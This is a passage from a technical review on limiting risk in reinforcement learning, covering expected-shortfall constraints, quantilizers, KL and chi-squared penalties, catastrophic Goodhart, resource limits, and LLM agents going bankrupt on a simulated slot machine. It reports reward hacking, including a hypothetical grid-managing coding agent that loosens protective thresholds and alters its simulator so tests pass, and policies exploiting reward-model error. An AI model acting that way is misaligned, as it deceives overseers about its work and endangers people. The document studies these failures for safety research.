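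Lee and colleagues add that none of the comparable methods in the benchmark's published results reached zero. But most constrained training limits the average total cost, and when that limit is above zero, the agent isn't trained to reach zero. The results therefore don't show which kind of limit reduces reward less at the same degree of safety.

Moghimi and Ku come closer to a direct comparison, though they use objectives instead of limits. One of their agents maximises ES over the whole return. Another chooses, at every step, the action with the best ES for the remaining return, always at the same level. The agent in the game of two bets abandoned its plan because it followed this second rule. The resulting policy generally maximises neither static nor nested ES.

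In a simulated trading task at the 50% level, the worst half of returns averaged 0.27 for the whole-return agent and 0.14 for the step-by-step agent. At the 20% level, the step-by-step agent had a slightly higher average over the worst fifth of returns (−0.17 against −0.21) but a much lower overall average (0.40 against 0.56). On this task at least, reapplying the measure at every step either worsened the low returns it was meant to improve or improved them slightly while considerably reducing the average return.

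### Losses too rare to appear in training

All these methods estimate the tail from sampled trajectories, and at a strict level few trajectories fall in the tail. At the 1% level, static ES uses one trajectory in a hundred, so a batch of 1,000 provides ten. Zhang and Godin compensated by generating more trajectories at stricter levels, with five times as many at 1% as at 5%.

Zhang and Godin's static agent trained at the 1% level lost an average of 9.42 in the worst 1% of test runs, while the one trained at the 5% level lost 5.26. Every nested agent trained at 5% also did better in the worst 1% than every nested agent trained at 1%. Zhang and Godin suspect that a few extreme samples made training unstable. A developer who cares about the worst 1% may therefore get better results by training on a larger share of outcomes.

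Training only on bad trajectories also discards what the agent could learn from good ones, a problem known as blindness to success. In Moghimi and Ku's version of Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft in gusty wind, the agent trained on the worst 20% of returns averaged −13.5 across that worst 20%. On the same measure, the method averaged −8.1 when trained on the average of all returns and −2.9 when trained on an equal mix of the two. Results varied so much between training runs that these differences are only suggestive, but they are in the same direction as those in the hedging results.

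More samples or a mixed objective can help with a 1% tail, but they do little about the losses in the terminal ES theorem. In the Black–Scholes example, the agent almost always finishes with 1.5, but owes 147,000 with a probability of 1.7 in ten million. There is an 84% chance that a million training trajectories would not include this loss. The worst 1% of the sample would then average 1.5, when the true figure is a debt of 1. If the loss occurred once, the sample figure would be a debt of about 13.

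Shapiro and Li prove a general result behind these jumps. If a loss of size κ has probability ε, and the other outcomes have an expected shortfall of ES₀, the overall ES is at least (1 − ε) × ES₀ + ε × κ. However small ε is, a large enough κ can make this bound arbitrarily high, while VaR hardly changes if ε is well below the level. Some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage of ES, but training can only account for losses that appear in its sample. If the simulator never produces the crash, a policy that sells protection against it appears to earn income without risk, whether the limit uses static ES, nested ES or a per-step measure.

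## Limits on how far a policy may depart from a reference policy

A risk limit needs an estimate of the possible losses, and training data can miss the largest ones. Other limits don't need this estimate. They cap how much more likely any course of action can be under the agent's policy than under a reference policy, such as the way people usually do the task. If the reference policy rarely causes a disaster, the agent should rarely cause one either, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous.

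### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions the reference policy might take by expected utility, keeps the top share q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its reference probability. It imitates the reference policy when q = 1 and, in the limit as q approaches zero, always takes the action with the highest expected utility among those the reference policy might take.

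An action in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and the others become impossible. Any harm is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected cost rises by at most the same factor, provided that costs can't be negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The guarantee is only relative, so with q = 0.1 a one-in-a-million chance of disaster can rise to one in 100,000, and a 5% chance can rise to 50%.

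Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on cost has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. Suppose the designer knows the average cost of the reference policy but not which actions cause it. If a strategy makes one action 50 times as likely, the whole cost might come from that action, so the average cost could rise 50-fold. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest increase in any action's probability. The quantilizer limits this increase to a factor of 1/q, and it maximises expected utility within that limit by giving the best actions the full increase and never taking the rest.

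### One plan or many actions

The factor of 1/q applies to each draw, so an agent that quantilizes every action separately can depart much further from the reference policy. In the game of two bets, suppose the reference player stakes everything with 10% probability in each round and otherwise stakes a fifth of its current wealth. The agent ranks its options by mean final wealth and uses q = 0.1.

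| | Chance of staking everything twice | Chance of ruin | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference player | 1% | 7.8% | 111.5 |
| Quantilizing the whole plan | 10% | 42.4% | 126.7 |
| Quantilizing each round | 100% | 64% | 144 |

Staking everything makes up the best tenth of the options in each round, so an agent that quantilizes each round separately always does it. This makes staking everything in every round 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas quantilizing the whole plan makes it only 10 times as likely.

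An agent that quantilizes each action with q = 0.1 can make each action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a plan of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row and the reference policy takes each with probability 10%, the reference policy causes it once in 10 billion runs on average. An agent that quantilizes each action could cause it every time, while one that quantilizes whole plans would cause it at most once in a billion runs. To keep the total factor at 10 while quantilizing each action, q would have to be about 0.79 for ten actions and 0.998 for a thousand.

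Whole plans are harder to rank, because in an uncertain environment a plan has to cover every situation that may arise. One approximate method is to draw ten plans from the reference policy and carry out the best. As with training for the best of k attempts, this makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. But the agent must predict how each plan would turn out without trying it.

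Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It assumes that hidden costs add up over the states the agent visits. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio between the time it spends in any state and the time the reference policy spends there. Both measures of time give more weight to earlier states. If ten ordinary-looking actions lead to a disastrous state, the penalty applies to the agent's extra visits to that state compared with the reference policy.

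*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find the exact policy in polynomial time, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of states. This version needs a known environment, and it misses harm that depends on the order of events unless the state records that order. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studies quantilization over many steps, for agents whose observed reward may be wrong. It assumes an ergodic setting, where the agent can always return to any state, which excludes permanent ruin.

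### When imitation is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an agent's true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the reference policy's performance by k on average, it lowers a quantilizer's average performance by at most k/q. In the game, quantilizing the whole plan raises mean wealth by 15.2 but could raise the average hidden loss from k to 10k. Quantilizing is therefore guaranteed to beat imitation on average only if k is below about 1.7.

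The guarantee weakens if some actions have hidden benefits, because these can offset larger hidden costs in the reference policy's average. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and hidden benefits of at most 5, the quantilizer's hidden cost can reach 55 instead of 10. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs are bounded, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden costs have a maximum but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation.

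Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and outperformed the reward-maximising agents on the true measure of performance in all three tasks.

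The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to copy them imperfectly, so they may not have achieved the guaranteed performance.

MIRI's announcement also says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where common actions have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer might hand its task over to an unrestricted maximiser, but this is unlikely if the reference policy would almost never do so.

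### The KL penalty

Developers of language models usually limit departures from a reference policy with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward U while staying close to its earlier version, the reference policy π₀. The new policy π maximises

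E[U] − w × KL, where KL = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The sum runs over all possible answers x, and w sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the average logarithm of the factor by which the new policy changes an answer's probability, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Because KL uses logarithms, it adds up over steps, whereas the quantilizer's factors multiply. Quantilizing one action with q = 0.1 gives a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and quantilizing ten gives 23. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which is enough for the new policy to always give an answer that used to appear once in 22,000 attempts.

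KL is an average, so a huge increase in a very unlikely outcome can be cheap. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to 1% costs

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The outcome becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the large logarithm has a weight of only 1% in the average. If the outcome earns a reward of r and everything else earns zero, the change adds about 0.01r to the mean reward. This exceeds the penalty once r is above about 8.2w, where w is the penalty's weight. The best policy would give the outcome a probability of 2.2% if r is 10w, and 99.8% if r is 20w.

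With a KL penalty of weight w, the highest value any policy can reach is w × ln E₀[exp(U/w)], where U is the total reward and E₀ is the average under the reference policy. This is the entropic objective used in the search for a single excellent solution, with β = 1/w. An agent under a KL penalty therefore still prefers rare large rewards, and this preference is stronger when the penalty is weaker.

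### Heavy-tailed error

A reward U is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) × P(U > x) grows without bound as x grows, for every s > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can't bound the mean of such a reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high mean reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

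The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of rewards U above a high threshold t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. These rewards are larger than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P₀(U > t)), where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

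For example, let P₀(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, and let c = 10. In each row of the table, the mean reward rises by about 15. The last column gives χ², another measure of divergence, which is explained below.

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

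If the tail fell exponentially instead, as e^(−x), the same procedure would cost about 10 nats at every threshold.

To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that each action has a predictable effect, such as adding a token to the text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. If V is light-tailed, keeping the KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero keeps the mean of V close to its mean under the reference policy. A policy can therefore earn a very large reward from errors without being any more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

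Kwa and colleagues argue that if the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If V and X are normal with variances of 1 and 4, for example, the best policy raises the mean of V by 1/w and the mean of X by 4/w. Most of the extra reward is error, but true value still rises. Light tails don't always guarantee this, because with an exponential tail of e^(−x) the penalised objective has no maximum once w falls to 1.

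The assumption that errors are independent of answer quality is also strong. If large errors occur only for answers of ordinary quality, selecting answers with very high rewards yields mostly ordinary answers with large errors, even if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence may explain why heavy optimisation of a reward model made answers worse in earlier experiments.

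The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and KL will more likely grow together, so true value could rise too. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold KL at a fixed target, as some training methods do. Once the reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

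Heavy-tailed errors can also affect quantilizers. When errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, answers above a very high reward threshold are no better on average than ordinary ones. A quantilizer with a tiny q would select such answers, so its selection would bring no benefit, though its limit on harm would still hold.

### Penalties on large ratios

The χ² divergence (chi-squared) uses squared ratios instead of logarithms:

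χ² = E₀[(π/π₀)²] − 1.

Raising an outcome from one in a million to 1% has a χ² of about 100, more than 1,000 times its KL. In the table above, the same gain in mean reward becomes more expensive under χ² as the threshold rises, so the agent can't escape the penalty by moving to rarer outcomes. In general, the increase in mean reward is at most

√(χ² × variance of U under the reference policy).

With a tail of 1/x³, a χ² of 1 permits a gain of at most 0.87, while a KL of 1 permits an unlimited gain. The χ² bound is useless if the variance is infinite, as it is with a tail of 1/x^1.5. The χ² penalty for the same procedure then also falls to zero, and only a penalty on a higher power of the ratio would stop it. Similarly, a concave limit on losses needs a higher γ when extreme states are more valuable. A cap on the ratio itself, as in a quantilizer, bounds the gain whenever the average size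 of the reward is finite.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL of 2.3 and a χ² of 9. Other policies with the same KL or χ² can do far more to make a rare harm likely:

| Limit | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|
| KL of at most 2.3 | 20% |
| χ² of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| No outcome more than 10 times as likely | 0.001% |

The stricter limits also restrict rare good answers. A brilliant proof that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts is subject to the same maximum as the harm.

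### Whether learned rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

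A direct search for texts that Starling would score highly found one that scored about 1.9 above average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. Heavy-tailed errors therefore don't seem to have been a practical problem for these two models.

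The evidence is limited because a sample of 16,000 texts has a 98% chance of missing a one-in-a-million outcome, and the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Both models are also small by current standards. The results provide little evidence about agents rewarded for something measured directly, such as trading profit, which is known to be heavy-tailed.

Developers can always make a reward light-tailed by capping it. But for a trading agent, the extreme values are part of what the designer cares about. Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent with capped rewards has no reason to consider how large a huge gain or loss is. A floor on the reward for losses would have the same effect as limited liability, since losses beyond the floor would not reduce the agent's reward any further.

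### Limiting capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a broader case for restricting optimisation. It studies agents that know their environment well and pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Most conceivable outcomes are bad for people, but an unskilled agent can't bring them about. A highly capable agent can reach whichever outcome scores best, so the objective has to rank the attainable outcomes correctly.

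A coding agent that manages a power grid might earn reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then change the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can correct the reward once they know about this flaw. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, specifying a safe objective in advance requires an amount of information that grows with the number of alternatives the agent might need. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent could need millions or billions of such outcomes.

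The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's preferences have more structure than that, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

The same work also shows that an imperfect objective can be useful if the agent is only moderately optimised. The agent starts from a distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that distribution. If some of these policies are better than others, some objective containing very little information, combined with a suitable penalty strength, improves on the starting point. This result doesn't conflict with Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because it assumes a finite set of outcomes, which rules out heavy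 tails. But the work doesn't show how to find the right penalty strength. If the penalty is too weak, the agent can still reach the catastrophic outcomes, and if it is too strong, the agent gains almost nothing.

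## How running out of resources changes a reward-maximiser's choices

A quantilizer and a KL penalty both change how an agent chooses its actions, whereas a runtime limit relies on a separate program that watches the run and blocks an action, or stops the run, when the agent breaks a rule. A capable agent will take the rule into account when planning. If the run ends when the agent runs out of resources, even an agent with linear utility can become reckless in some situations and timid in others.

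### What a runtime limit binds

| What the limit binds | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of one action | A trading program may stake at most 50 at a time |
| Set of allowed actions | It may buy shares but not options |
| Rate | It may place at most ten orders a minute |
| Number of steps | The run ends after ten turns |
| Total budget | It may use a million tokens in the whole run |
| Minimum balance, with forced termination | The run ends if its account falls to zero |

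Caps on action size and lists of allowed actions apply identically at every step, and a rate limit depends only on what the agent did recently. Under step limits, total budgets and minimum balances, each choice affects what the agent can do for the rest of the run. Operators often combine several limits. For the coding-agent experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) limited each run to ten turns, 40 minutes and, in most conditions, a fixed number of tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal budgets, such as the tokens a model uses for reasoning, from external ones, such as the money, time or warehouse space that its actions commit.

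Bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, show how a total budget differs from a minimum balance. In a budgeted bandit, each choice uses up some of the budget and rewards don't refill it. The run is certain to end, so the agent looks for the options with the highest reward per unit of budget used. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study an agent whose rewards go into its budget. Gains prolong its run and losses can end it early, so its attitude to risk matters.

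### A check the agent has to pass

Suppose an agent's account must hold at least 2 units at the next check. If it does, the agent continues and expects to earn another 10. If it doesn't, the agent stops and keeps what it has. The agent's utility is linear, so it values each option at its expected holding at the check plus 10 times its chance of passing.

| Units held | Option | Average holding | Chance of passing | Total value |
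|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 0.5 for certain | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30% chance of doubling, otherwise lose everything | 0.6 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 2 | Do nothing | 2 | 100% | 12 |
| 2 | 80% chance of gaining 2, 20% chance of losing 1 | 3.4 | 80% | 11.4 |

With 1 unit, the agent takes a gamble that loses 0.4 on average and turns down a certain gain. With 2 units, it refuses a gamble that gains 1.4 on average. With 3, it would accept that gamble, because even a loss would leave it with the required 2. The check for those 2 units causes all of these choices, although they resemble the choices of an agent with S-shaped utility.

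Both choices depend on how much continuing is worth. The gamble at 1 is attractive only if continuing is worth more than 3, and the agent refuses the gamble at 2 only if continuing is worth more than 7. If continuing is worth 5, the agent takes both gambles.

A rule that ends the run at zero doesn't always have these effects. In the game of two bets, an agent with no money also has to stop, yet the risk-neutral agent still stakes everything. Its bets scale with its wealth, so an agent with very little money can expect to gain almost as little from later bets as one with none. In the threshold example, by contrast, continuing is worth 10 whether the agent passes with 2 units or with 20.

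### Survival bandits

Riou and colleagues were thinking of clinical trials, where doctors choose treatments for one patient after another and the trial stops if harm reaches a level set by an ethics committee. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent can explore early and profit later, but here early exploration may end the run. They proved that for any policy, there are cases where its shortfall against the best available choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Even an agent that knows the best option can go broke. If it starts with 3 units and each round wins 1 with probability 0.6 or loses 1 otherwise, its chance of eventually going broke is (0.4/0.6)³ ≈ 30%.

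Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, gave the agent full knowledge of the odds, to isolate the effect of the limit. If R is the reward in a round, the budget b changes according to

b(t) = b(t−1) + max(−b(t−1), R),

and the run ends when it reaches zero. The agent maximises its total reward, but counts a loss only up to the budget it has left. The value of having budget b is therefore

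v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + E[value of the next budget, or zero if the run has ended].

The possibility of running out of resources encourages a reward-maximiser to take risks because it limits how much the agent can lose. It also encourages caution because the agent earns future rewards only if it survives.

One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

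| Action | Possible rewards | Mean | Mean with losses cut off at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a satisfaction of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer. It would do so at any satisfaction below 50, even though the moderate answer is better on average.

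In a long conversation, the same assistant is cautious at low satisfaction. A moderate answer can't end the conversation once satisfaction is above 20. Starting from 10, the assistant can reach 21 by asking eleven questions, or by giving one very detailed answer and asking one question. The second way saves nine rounds, each worth a reward of about 7, but has a 5% chance of losing the rest of the conversation. With more than about 180 rounds left, the expected loss is greater than the 63 gained. This rough estimate agrees with the exact solution that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant stops taking the risk between 100 and 200 rounds.

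### When preferences shift

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general conditions for these shifts. An agent whose budget could absorb the largest possible loss in every remaining round always picks the action with the highest mean. At small budgets, it picks the action most likely to survive the next round if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

Here β is the smallest margin by which that action's survival probability exceeds any other action's, and ε is the largest immediate reward the agent could give up by choosing it. v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of continuing from the next round. Over a long horizon, v_max grows with the number of rounds. If a poor agent can recover within a few rounds, v_max − v_min grows much more slowly, so even a small survival advantage is enough to justify choosing that action.

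That reasoning holds only if the agent has an action that is safe at low budgets, such as asking for more detail. If every action can end the run, the prospects of an agent with a low budget may stay a fixed proportion below those of an agent with a high budget. In that case, the required β doesn't shrink to zero, however long the horizon is.

A second theorem concerns survival to the end of the run. If an action leads to survival with probability P, and surviving runs earn ν on average, its value is νP − b(1 − P), because a ruined agent loses only its budget, b. The agent picks the action with the best chance of long-term survival if doing so reduces the expected loss of budget by at least as much as it reduces νP.

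Near the end of the run, the agent turns to risk. Let U be an action's average upside, which counts every loss as zero. If the budget is so small that any loss would end the run, the agent picks the action with the highest U over another action whenever

U(first) − U(other) ≥ v_max × P(other gains) − v_min × P(first gains) + b.

In the last round both values of continuing are zero, so the difference in upside only has to be at least b. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It guarantees that the assistant chooses the very detailed answer only when satisfaction is 0.5 or less, whereas direct calculation puts the threshold at 50.

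Jarne Ornia and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical experiments, where they compared the agent's total reward with what it would earn by getting the best mean reward in every round. In the assistant example, the agent earned more than this with small budgets and short horizons, because it didn't count its excess losses. It earned less with small budgets and long horizons, because it played safe. With large budgets, the difference almost disappeared. The results were very similar with ten randomly generated actions, where the best action had a mean of 8.11 and the next best 3.37.

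A third experiment offers two coins. The safe coin always pays 1, while the risky coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. An agent that starts with 1 and has three rounds should flip the risky coin first. By its own count, this gives an average final wealth of 6.88, compared with 6.50 if it starts with the safe coin. With ten rounds, it should start with the safe coin.

### When someone else pays the difference

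The human who deploys the agent may have to pay for losses that the agent doesn't count. In the three-round coin game, the agent's best plan ends in a debt of 9 with probability 62.5%. If the human has to cover that debt, the plan leaves them with an average of 1.25, while always flipping the safe coin would leave them with 4. The agent prefers the riskier plan because its own losses stop at zero, even though it has no bias towards risk and its reward correctly describes each outcome.

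A mismatch in horizons causes a similar conflict. An assistant that plans 100 rounds ahead will risk ending the conversation, but a user who expects 300 rounds would prefer that it didn't take that risk. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed to make a safer action preferable is proportional to the value of the current position divided by the safer action's survival advantage. A longer horizon therefore makes an agent less reckless, but can make it too timid. In this example, the assistant would ask the user eleven questions before giving any help.

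Increasing the penalty for the harmful outcome has no effect at low budgets. At a satisfaction of 10, the assistant treats rewards of −100 and −1,000 both as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding an alternative action instead, and prove that this can always rule out the harmful action if the two actions have no outcomes in common. This condition holds here because asking for detail always has a neutral outcome and the very detailed answer never does. In the last round at a satisfaction of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral outcome is enough to rule out the very detailed answer.

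They add that if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, no change in rewards could prevent the harmful outcome at low satisfaction, but their formula suggests otherwise. Only a moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, so raising the reward for that outcome from −20 to 5 would make the moderate answer better than the very detailed one in the last round, however low the satisfaction. This isn't a good solution, because it would reward the assistant for displeasing the user. A designer who controls the training signal might do better to record the full loss of 100 when the run ends, which the model excludes by assumption but a training program could allow.

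In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) added a term for aversion to ruin to the agent's objective, and their policies did better than earlier ones in simulations. Such a term works well where a safe option exists. In the threshold example, however, penalising the agent for being stopped has the same effect as raising the value of continuing. It would make the agent with 2 units more cautious and the agent with 1 unit even more willing to gamble.

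### Growth, decline and irreversible failure

Risk attitudes can reverse even without limited liability. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026), the agent counts every loss in full. Its state is its distance from a catastrophe at zero, from which it can't return. Each round, it chooses between a safe action, which changes the distance by a fixed amount, and a risky one. The reward equals the change in distance, with a further penalty for reaching zero. The agent discounts future rewards by 5% a round.

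| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Mean of risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Penalty for catastrophe | 100 | 100,000 |
| Better action on average | Risky | Safe |
| Best action near catastrophe | Safe, in the nearest 30 states | Risky, in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth environment, the safe action moves the agent away from danger until a single loss can no longer destroy it. In the decline environment, the safe action leads to certain ruin, which only a win can postpone. The threshold example includes the same two situations. With 2 units, the agent can pass the check by doing nothing, but with 1 unit, even the safe gain isn't enough.

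Chen solved 495 versions of the problem with different odds, payoffs and discount rates. In all 69 decline versions, the agent gambled in the states nearest catastrophe. But this depends on how bad catastrophe is, because surviving longer in decline also means more rounds of losses. With the payoffs in the table and a penalty of only 100, as in the growth example, an agent one step from catastrophe would take the safe action. It would gamble only if the penalty were at least roughly 370.

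In growth, the value of the agent's position follows an S-shaped curve. Near catastrophe, each safe step brings the profitable risky bets one round closer, so value rises faster and faster with distance. Further away, extra distance makes less and less difference. Chen measures the asymmetry by dividing the fall in value after a loss by the rise after a win. Far from catastrophe this ratio approaches

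λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z), where δ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1 and 0 < z < 1.

In the formula, p is the probability of winning, r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, and δ is the discount factor, which is 0.95 in the example. The growth example gives a ratio of 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for human loss aversion. Even when wins and losses are equal in size, the ratio is 1.55 at p = 0.55, 2.14 at 0.65 and 4.34 at 0.80. The formula's median error across 343 growth versions was 0.14%.

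The resemblance to human loss aversion is limited. When the agent is far from catastrophe, both changes in value are tiny, and it takes the risky action because that action has the higher mean. It therefore accepts good bets even when the ratio is above 2. Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour, and the model has only one resource and two actions.

### What the agent has to know and value

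An agent can learn the consequences of a limit from experience, without being told about the limit or calculating its effects. Chen trained an agent by trial and error for 500,000 episodes without giving it the odds, though it could always observe its distance from catastrophe. Its estimated values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline, and it learned the same reversal.

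An agent that can't observe its remaining resources must behave the same way whether they are plentiful or nearly gone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with the example of a car in a slow queue. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but a 10% chance of causing a crash. With one place to go and one step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which gives it a 90% chance of arriving, compared with 88% if it overtakes straight away. Trained agents learned to adjust their risk like this only when their input included the remaining time.

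Language models may know the rule and still not apply it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues described the coin game to five models. When encouraged to think for as long as necessary, the three reasoning models all started with the risky coin in the three-round game and the safe coin in the ten-round game. When asked for a quick answer to the three-round game, all three chose the safe coin, as did the two models without extended reasoning. The researchers present these trials as illustrations, not statistical evidence. In practice, agents may hardly respond to a limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), one agent made almost the same number of searches with a budget of 30 as with 100. Nabi and colleagues found that announcing a token cap helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence.

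The agent's objective also has to count rewards that come after the check, but the agent doesn't need any desire to survive. If training scores each task separately and leaves out later rewards, the agent in the threshold example takes the certain 0.5 at 1 unit and accepts the good gamble at 2. A heavy discount can have part of the same effect. If the agent values the future 10 at only 5 today, it still gambles below the threshold but no longer plays safe above it.

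Developers can also remove a limit's influence during training. Pardo and colleagues recommend this for time limits that exist only to keep training runs short. When the limit cuts off a run, the training program adds the estimated value of continuing from the last state, so the agent learns as if the run had gone on. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. But a robot trained to cover as much distance as possible within a fixed time learned to throw itself forward at the end.

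The same method would work for the check in the threshold example. If the training program credited the agent with 10 whether or not it passed, the agent would choose as though there were no check. But the agent would have no reason to save its resources, and could run out more often.

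## Caps on language-model agents that gamble, trade and use tools

An agent may be exposed to extreme outcomes because its objective rewards them, or because it misjudges the odds or keeps betting in a game it can't beat. A cap limits the damage in both cases, but an agent that seeks extreme outcomes will take as much risk as the cap allows and look for risks it doesn't cover. Studies of language-model agents under caps have so far found more evidence of error than of agents deliberately seeking extreme outcomes.

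### A slot machine with a free choice of stake

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet wins with probability 30% and pays three times the stake, so each dollar staked loses 10 cents on average and the best choice is not to play. The game ends when the model stops or runs out of money. Every bet is $10 in one version, while in the other the model chooses any whole-dollar bet from $5 to $100.

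The prompt could include any combination of five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the odds. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 combinations under each betting rule.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free choice | Total staked per game, $10 bets | Total staked per game, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
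| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $58 | $177 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51 | $483 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $38 | $182 |

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. A player who starts with $100 and stakes $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to go broke, and has only a 2.8% chance of losing the first ten in a row. A player who stakes the whole $100 at once has a 70% chance of going broke. The comparison shows that a low stake cap protects the money, but not whether the harm comes from larger bets or from the freedom to choose them.

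### Freedom to choose or a wider range

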